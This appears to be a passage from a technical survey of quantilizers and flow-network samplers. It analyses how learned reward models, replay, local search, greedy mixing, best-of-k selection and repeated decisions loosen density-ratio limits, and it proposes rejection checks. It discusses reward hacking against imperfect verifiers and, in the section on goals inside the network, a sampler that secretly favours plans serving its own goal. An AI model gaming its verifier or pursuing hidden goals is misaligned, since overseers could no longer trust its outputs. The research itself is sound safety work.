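Hard search improved results on these tasks when the planner used the true reward and worsened them when it used a learned one. The reward model trained on human labels gave the worst result. It matched 97% of the held-out comparisons, yet the robot never opened the drawer in 20 runs, often pulling at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The cloned policy on its own opened it every time. Further tests suggested that the problem lay in 55 pairs the labeller had called ties. When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, the robot opened the drawer in six of ten runs with hard search.

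The reward model trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels was 88% accurate on held-out comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's own proposals. Anyone checking a proxy for a learned sampler should therefore test it on the sampler's draws. When half of the 500 labels went to episodes that the planner had produced, the return under hard search rose from 504 to 834.

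At the same KL divergence from the proposals, exponential and chi-squared weights gave similar true returns, so chi-squared weights helped mainly when they kept the planner closer to the proposals. This doesn't contradict the earlier heavy-tail example, because the robot experiments measured average returns over 10 or 20 runs, which are little evidence about the rare outcomes that distinguish KL from chi-squared divergence.

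Bakshi and Bose also proved a limit on how misleading the apparent gain can be. If the reward model's error has standard deviation σ across the proposals, the true gain from reweighting them differs from the apparent gain by at most

σ · √(chi-squared divergence).

For picking the best of 256 plans, the square root is about 16. If the scores are normally distributed, the best plan is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so the guaranteed gain is positive only if the error's standard deviation is less than about a sixth of the scores' standard deviation.

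Their calibrated planner estimates σ from 100 ranked pairs of its own proposals and searches only as hard as this bound justifies. On the drawer and plate tasks, it kept 86% to 94% of the cloned policy's return and succeeded in every run. With the human-label reward model, it stopped searching. In these tests, the pairs were ranked by true return, which a real robot wouldn't have. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the planner relied too heavily on the reward model and opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With the other author's rankings, it succeeded in all ten. A simple correction for ties also fixed the calibration based on the first person's rankings.

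A separate test of best-of-N shows that a system can perform worse than its base distribution even with a moderate cap on each decision. With a reward model trained on 500 synthetic pairs, choosing the best of 16 noisy actions gave a return of 530 on the drawer task, compared with 755 for one noisy action. With 2,000 pairs, selection helped at every N tested. The first result is consistent with Taylor's bound, which limits the hidden cost to 16 times that of the base distribution but doesn't guarantee an improvement. The bound also applies to each decision separately, and the robot makes 150 decisions per episode.

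The planner in these experiments executes an average of plans, which may behave unlike any of them, whereas a reward-proportional sampler draws a single plan. Drawing a single plan according to the weights did worse than averaging on two tasks, so the reported returns may understate the problem for a true sampler.

### Scheduling with a cheap proxy

In *Robust Scheduling with GFlowNets*, Zhang, Rainone and colleagues (2023) trained a flow network on a reward they knew to be inaccurate. The task is to assign the operations of a computer program to four identical devices and order them so that each runs only after the operations whose results it needs. The aim is a high speedup, which is the running time on one device divided by the running time on four. Testing a schedule on the intended hardware is slow, so training uses a faster proxy that assumes exactly known running times and instant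 data transfer.

The log-reward is (speedup − 4)/σ, where σ is a temperature. The network takes σ as an input, so one trained network can sample more or less selectively. The tests used σ = 0.005, which gives a schedule with a speedup of 3.25 a reward 22,000 times that of one with 3.20. Because the sampler draws in proportion to reward, it strongly favors schedules that score even slightly higher on the proxy.

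The network generated 1,000 schedules, the proxy picked the best 100, and a more realistic target measure picked the best of those. Zhang, Rainone and colleagues simulated the targets instead of using physical hardware. One had noisy running times, one had limited bandwidth between devices, and one had long delays before each transfer. Schedules with similarly high proxy scores could differ by a factor of two on a target. These are the speedups for one program of about 78 operations:

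| Method | Proxy | Noisy times | Limited bandwidth | Long delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List scheduling, a rule that gives one schedule | 3.23 | 2.75 | 1.02 | 1.74 |
| Genetic algorithm, best 100 | 3.22 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| PPO, best 100 | 3.28 | 3.07 | 1.38 | 1.87 |
| Flow network, best 100 | 3.21 | 3.05 | 1.78 | 2.11 |

The flow network had the lowest proxy score but the best results on two of the three targets, beating PPO by 29% and 13%. With noisy running times, the flow network and PPO were about equal. The flow network's schedules were also the most diverse, and its results varied much less between runs. PPO used a higher temperature and an entropy bonus that shrank during training, so it was optimizing a different objective.

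On four real programs not used in training, the flow network beat the genetic algorithm by 8% to 12% on the targets. The flow network's proxy score was also 5% higher, so part of that gain came from better schedules in general. PPO failed to converge on these programs. Its schedules were more diverse than the flow network's by one of three measures, but they were slow, so diversity alone didn't ensure good performance.

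The gain in this experiment comes from generating varied candidates and then measuring the target directly. A quantilizer's bound is meant to limit harms that nobody can measure, and the scheduling method has no such limit. If some schedules ran quickly but occasionally corrupted the program's data, neither the proxy nor the target would penalize them. The sampler also has no trusted base distribution, so nothing limits how much more often it could produce such schedules than a careful engineer would.

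## How training and use can bring back optimization pressure

Even if a designer gives the scheduling network a trusted base distribution and capped weights, its density ratios could end up far above the intended limit. The sampler's error on a plan multiplies the ratio that the target allows. With q = 0.01, the target allows a ratio of up to 100, so a plan that training leaves 50 times too likely can reach a ratio of 5,000. Selecting among the sampler's outputs can multiply the ratio again.

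### Replay that favours high rewards

*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) proposed reward-prioritized replay because its samplers still drew too many low-reward objects after long training. Each replay batch takes a fixed share of its objects from the top of the reward ranking and the rest from below. *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) takes half of each batch from the best 10% of stored trajectories and half from the other 90%, so a trajectory in the top group is drawn nine times as often as one in the rest.

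Replay leaves the ideal solution unchanged, but when a network can't meet all the balance conditions, training mainly reduces the errors on the objects it replays. Wang and colleagues tried the 2023 scheme on their arithmetic task, where all roughly 6,400 solutions have the same task score. A sampler trained with trajectory balance found about 104 of them, compared with 5 under their standard replay by reward.

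If the target gives all solutions equal weight but the sampler spreads its draws over only 5 of them, each of those 5 is 1,280 times too likely. This error would lower a quantilizer's effective q from 0.01 to about 0.000008.

*An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of Using a Replay Buffer* (2023) compares training without replay, with random replay, and with replay of the highest-reward trajectories. Repeating the comparison on a quantilizer's target, with density ratios as the metric instead of the number of modes found, would measure how much optimization pressure the replay rule adds.

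The training loss can be low even when the sampler doesn't match its target distribution. *Rethinking GFlowNet Training* shows that when the gradient also accounts for where the network samples, the network can lower its measured loss by avoiding regions with large errors. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) illustrates a related failure on a ring-shaped target, where a sampler trained with occasional random actions can draw too often from a region it has already learned and misrepresent others. Measuring the loss on trajectories from a fixed source, such as the base distribution, can reveal errors in regions the sampler no longer visits.

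### Local search around good objects

Kim and colleagues add a search step before each update. The program samples four objects. For each one, it undoes about half of the construction steps with the backward policy, rebuilds the object with the forward policy, and keeps the new version only if its reward is higher. It does this seven times, so each survivor would be the best of eight draws if the rebuilt versions were independent of the originals. Every version, including the rejected ones, goes into the replay store, and training then favours the top 10%.

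The table shows the accuracy measure from the benchmarks section, which compares the samples' average reward with the target average and is capped at 100%.

| Task | Accuracy, trajectory balance | Accuracy, with local search | Modes found, trajectory balance | Modes found, with local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecules | 98% | 100% | 699 | 793 |
| Protein binders | 100% | 100% | 706 | 5,228 |
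| DNA sequences | 86% | 97% | 320 | 316 |
| RNA sequences, first target | 33% | 87% | 10 | 32 |

On RNA, the average reward stayed below the target even with local search, so the search was correcting a sampler that wasn't selective enough. On protein binders, both samplers scored 100%, although one found seven times as many modes as the other. Because the score is capped at 100%, we can't tell from it whether local search pushed the average reward past the target. Niu and colleagues measured the whole distribution and found that local search usually worsened the fit.

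Kim and colleagues also tested a gentler rule, which accepts or rejects each rebuilt object with a Metropolis step designed to preserve sampling in proportion to reward. With this rule, the average reward of the best 100 objects was 0.59 instead of 0.61 on small molecules and 6.84 instead of 6.87 on protein binders, so a designer loses little by using it. By contrast, *Flow of Reasoning* (2024), which trains language models, searches only around the highest-reward trajectory in each batch.

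### Higher reward exponents

Raising the reward to a power changes the sampler's target distribution. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that molecules that bind ten times as strongly can be more than a thousand times rarer, so a sampler with no exponent seldom draws them. The paper reports that exponents from 3 to 10 are common.

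This rarity makes exponents dangerous for a quantilizer. Suppose the base distribution produces objects with reward 10 once in a thousand draws, objects with reward 100 once in a million, and otherwise objects with reward 1. A perfect sampler that multiplies the base probability by the reward raised to an exponent then has these density ratios:

| Exponent | Share of draws with reward 100 | Largest density ratio |
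|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 99 |
| 2 | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| 3 | 33% | 330,000 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 999,000 |

Estimating the average weight W before training would show that the guarantee has been lost. With the top reward scaled to 1, W is 0.000003 at exponent 3. A sample of 10,000 draws would probably contain no object with reward 100, but its average weight would still be about 0.000002, which is low enough to reveal the problem.

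High exponents also make training less reliable. In *QGFN*'s molecule experiments, raising the exponent increased the average reward until, at some point, the samples became much less diverse because the network had collapsed around a few high-reward points and stopped exploring.

### Reward errors that search uncovers

A training run evaluates the reward far more often than a single user would. Kim and colleagues used 32 evaluations per round, or 64,000 over 2,000 rounds and 160,000 on the longer RNA runs. Suppose the reward function badly overrates one in 100,000 of the objects that training visits. The chance of evaluating at least one such object is 47% with 64,000 evaluations and 80% with 160,000. Local search then explores the neighbourhood of that object, and prioritized replay repeatedly reuses it in training. An exact quantilizer with q = 0.01 would still sample it at most 100 times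 as often as the base distribution does.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier, one that sometimes accepts wrong answers. They drew at least 200 programs per task from each language model and accepted the first one that passed a benchmark's unit tests. They then used a larger set of tests to find the accepted programs that were wrong.

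Repeated attempts can't reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong. If 10% of a model's programs are correct and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests, a third of the passing programs are wrong, however many attempts the model gets. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10. It could be zero for a weak model if the penalty for a wrong program was larger than the reward for a correct one.

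This experiment selected among outputs and didn't train on them, so it is indirect evidence about training. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit its weaknesses. They add that they would have missed the gaps they found if they had used the same tests as both verifier and benchmark. It is therefore useful to keep a stricter check that is never used in training.

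As the section on quantilizers showed, sampling in proportion to reward doesn't prevent reward hacking. *EraseFlow* (2025), which uses flow networks to remove unwanted concepts from a generative model, infers the opposite from the flow equations. *Beyond the Proxy* (2025) notes that a learned reward model's errors can compromise the policy when training queries the model on unfamiliar objects.

*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) proves that random errors also matter most where the true reward is small. An error of 0.01 makes a plan with weight 1 about 1% too likely, but it makes a plan with weight 0.001 eleven times as likely as it should be. A quantilizer's target relies on such tiny weights to suppress bad plans. Even with these errors, capping the weights at 1 keeps any one of these plans from gaining more than the best plans do.

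### Greedy action values

A sampler that passes every test can become greedier afterwards, without retraining. *QGFN* trains a second network to predict Q, the expected reward after each possible action, and combines it with the flow network's forward policy. There are three versions, each with an adjustable setting p between 0 and 1:

- p-greedy takes the action with the highest Q with probability p, and otherwise follows the forward policy.
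- p-quantile removes the fraction p of actions with the lowest Q.
- p-of-max removes every action whose Q is below p times the highest.

*QGFN* motivates its method with an example of two doors. The left door leads to 100 more doors with a reward of 1 each, and the right door leads to a single reward of 100. Both sides have the same total reward, so a flow network picks each door half the time, while Q is 1 for the left door and 100 for the right. With p = 0.4, the p-greedy version picks the right door 70% of the time.

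This small change compounds over many steps. For the plans with 100 yes-or-no parts, suppose a flow network imitates the uniform base distribution perfectly. Mixing in the greedy choice with p = 0.4 raises the probability of the better option at each part from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4. The plan that takes the better option every time then has a density ratio of 1.4¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁴. Removing actions that carry half the probability at each step would give a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

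Diversity scores would not show this. On molecules, the average reward rose from 0.78 with trajectory balance to between 0.95 and 0.97 with the three versions, while the average similarity between samples stayed about the same or fell slightly. The removed actions also had non-negligible probability. In one test, the most likely removed action had an average probability of 0.035 under the forward policy, about 13 times what it would be if all actions were equally likely.

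The setting p also works at values not used in training, and even with a different version of the method, so a test of the trained network doesn't cover the system that people run. To keep density ratios within a limit, users have to compute them from the combined action probabilities, not from the forward policy alone.

### Keeping the best of k samples

People often draw k plans and keep the best. As with best-of-N selection from the base distribution, this makes any plan at most k times as likely as it is in a single draw. If the sampler makes each plan at most 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, selection raises that limit to k/q. With q = 0.1 and k = 100, the limit rises from 10 to 1,000.

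This limit holds no matter who selects or what score they use. A person who asks for ten plans and picks a favourite also weakens the guarantee tenfold, but may reduce the actual harm if they can recognize harmful plans.

The benefit of selecting the best of N draws grows slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a model with normally distributed rewards, where even perfect selection gains at most √(2 log N) standard deviations. The average gain is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that the loss from an imperfect reward model can grow faster, in proportion to √N, and constructed cases in which it does. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles the gain but can multiply the loss by 10. It also multiplies the limit on the density ratio by 100.

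*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* defines a "hacking threshold", beyond which more selection distorts the output without raising the true reward. Finding this threshold requires a measure of true reward that wasn't used for selection. Without one, the designer can count k, the number of draws per answer, toward the budget from the start. With a total budget of 100 and ten draws per answer, the sampler itself needs q = 0.1.

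### Repeated decisions

Quantilizing each decision separately can exceed any limit on the density ratio of the whole sequence, because the ratios for each decision multiply. Ten choices at q = 0.1 allow a ratio of 10¹⁰. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, each of which has a base probability of 0.1 and the highest utility at its step. The base distribution causes the disaster in one of every ten billion sequences on average, but the ten quantilizers cause it every time, because each one always picks the action with the highest utility.

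Harms from single decisions don't compound in this way. If the decisions don't affect each other and their costs add up, ten decisions at q = 0.1 have at most ten times the total hidden cost of ten base decisions. Compounding matters when harm depends on a combination of actions or when early actions change later situations.

Keeping the whole sequence within a ratio of 100 requires q = 0.63 at each of ten decisions. For the 150 decisions in one episode of Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments, it requires q = 0.97, which is almost plain imitation.

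### Whole plans, revisions and random outcomes

Sampling a complete plan once avoids the multiplication, because the limit of 1/q then applies to the entire plan. This is one of the main reasons to use a flow network for planning. However, many planners sample a plan, carry out its first step and then sample again, and each new sample is another quantilized decision.

For the plans with 100 yes-or-no parts, sampling once from the best 4% gives about 61 ones on average, and no plan has a density ratio above 25. Suppose the planner instead samples from the best 4% of the remaining possibilities before each part and keeps only the next choice. It then averages about 69 ones, and the plan with 100 ones has a density ratio above 10¹³. Committing to the first sampled plan prevents this increase. If circumstances force a revision, the designer has to count it as a new decision with its own factor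 of 1/q.

Random outcomes make commitment harder, because a fixed list of actions can't respond to them. A contingency plan can, since it specifies an action for every situation that might arise. Sampling a whole contingency plan once preserves the limit, because the world's random outcomes have the same probabilities under the sampler and the base distribution and so cancel from the density ratio. But with two possible outcomes per step, a ten-step contingency plan contains 1,023 choices.

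Recomputing the weights after each outcome can break the limit on the density ratio, even if the target never changes. Suppose one continuation in ten has weight 1 under the base distribution and the rest have weight 0, so no density ratio should exceed 10. If a setback after the first step leaves only one acceptable continuation in 1,000, a sampler that recomputes its weights will always pick an acceptable one, which raises the density ratio to 1,000. The sampler therefore becomes more selective after a setback, when an unusual plan may be most dangerous. Setting a minimum average weight helps, because the system then stops or returns to the base distribution if too few acceptable continuations remain.

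### Goals inside the network

A more speculative worry concerns the network itself. To sample good plans, a network may have to predict what each plan leads to, and training could then produce one that pursues a goal of its own. Such a network would sample correctly on familiar tasks but favour certain plans in situations where that serves its goal. The formula R(x)/Z doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best solution to the training problem, which the trained network may not match.

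Tiapkin and colleagues showed that training a flow network is a form of reinforcement learning, so arguments about the goals that reinforcement learning can produce apply to it too. But the training objective penalizes giving a plan too much probability as well as too little, so it never calls for making a plan as likely as possible. This property of the objective is only weak evidence about what a trained network has learned.

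Nobody appears to have tested flow networks for goals of this kind. Most existing ones build molecules, graphs or short sequences, which leave little room for such behaviour. A language model fine-tuned as a flow network is more concerning, because it may keep tendencies from its earlier training. A limit on density ratios helps whatever the cause, provided the system enforces it on every output. But with a limit of 100, a network could still make its preferred plans 100 times as likely, and this factor could grow over repeated decisions.

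### Rejecting plans whose density ratio is too high

The rejection step from the section on quantilizers addresses several of these problems, because it runs when people use the sampler. In its simplest form, the program computes the sampler's probability P(x) for each proposed plan and accepts the plan with probability

min(1, B · γ(x) / P(x)),

where γ(x) is the base probability and B is the cap. The chance of proposing and accepting x is then at most B · γ(x). As before, proposing until one plan passes limits the density ratio to B/A, where A is the share of proposals that pass, and this limit is weak when A is small.

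A different rule for rejected proposals removes the dependence on A. The program makes one proposal and, if it fails, draws from the base distribution instead. The probability of returning x is then at most

B · γ(x) + (1 − A) · γ(x),

so no density ratio exceeds B + 1. With up to N proposals before the fallback, the limit is N · B + 1. Huang, Block and colleagues' rejection sampler, which proposes from the base distribution, ends the same way: if every candidate fails, it returns one more base draw.

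For the sampler that collapsed onto 1% of the top set, repeating proposals until one was accepted gave a limit of 10,000 at B = 100. Making only one proposal, and drawing from the base distribution if it is rejected, lowers the limit to 101. However, 99% of the returned plans are then ordinary base draws, so low acceptance reduces performance instead of safety.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate P(x), which is hard to get when many trajectories lead to the same plan. A string built by adding letters at either end has 8,192 possible trajectories at length 14 and about 7 × 10³⁵ at length 120. Suppose the sampler reaches a 14-letter string 1% of the time, always by the same trajectory, while the backward policy gives all 8,192 equal probability. An estimate from ten backward trajectories has about a 0.1% chance of including the one the sampler uses. If it misses that trajectory, the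 estimate is zero and the check accepts the string every time. In general, underestimating P(x) by a factor f raises the limit to f · B + 1.

Applying the check to the trajectory that the sampler followed avoids the estimate, but it can reject far too many proposals. If the string has a base probability of one in a million and B is 100, an exact check would accept it once in 100 proposals, while the trajectory check would accept it about once in 820,000.

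Language models avoid this difficulty because each text has only one trajectory, so its probability can be computed exactly. Different texts can describe the same plan, but the limit holds for each text and therefore for their total probability. The program must use the probabilities of the distribution it samples from, including the effects of any temperature, filter or greedy mixing. Choosing the best of k checked plans multiplies the limit by k again.

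The base distribution causes a deeper problem when it is itself a learned model of people's behaviour. If the model overstates the probability that people would choose a plan, the limit relative to people rises by the same factor. Suppose people would choose a catastrophic plan once in a trillion times, but the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The model overstates the probability by a factor of a million, so a check that allows about 100 times the model's probability can pass the plan about 100 million times as often as people would choose it. This error is hard to rule out with data, because a million demonstrations without the plan show only that people probably choose it at a rate below three in a million.

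*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) develops a method close to this check. The method uses calibration data to find the largest cap on the density ratio that keeps a measured risk below a chosen level, and enforces the cap by rejection sampling or a Metropolis method. This gives a principled way to choose B for measurable harms, but a quantilizer's bound also covers harms that people can't measure.

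The reference policy can be either the original safe policy or the constrained policy from the previous round. If it is the previous round's policy, the density ratios can multiply across updates. After five updates with a cap of 10 on each ratio, a plan could be 100,000 times as likely as under the original policy. The ratios can also multiply if a developer retrains the base model on plans that the system has selected. Developers can prevent this by keeping a frozen copy of the original base distribution and measuring every density ratio against it.
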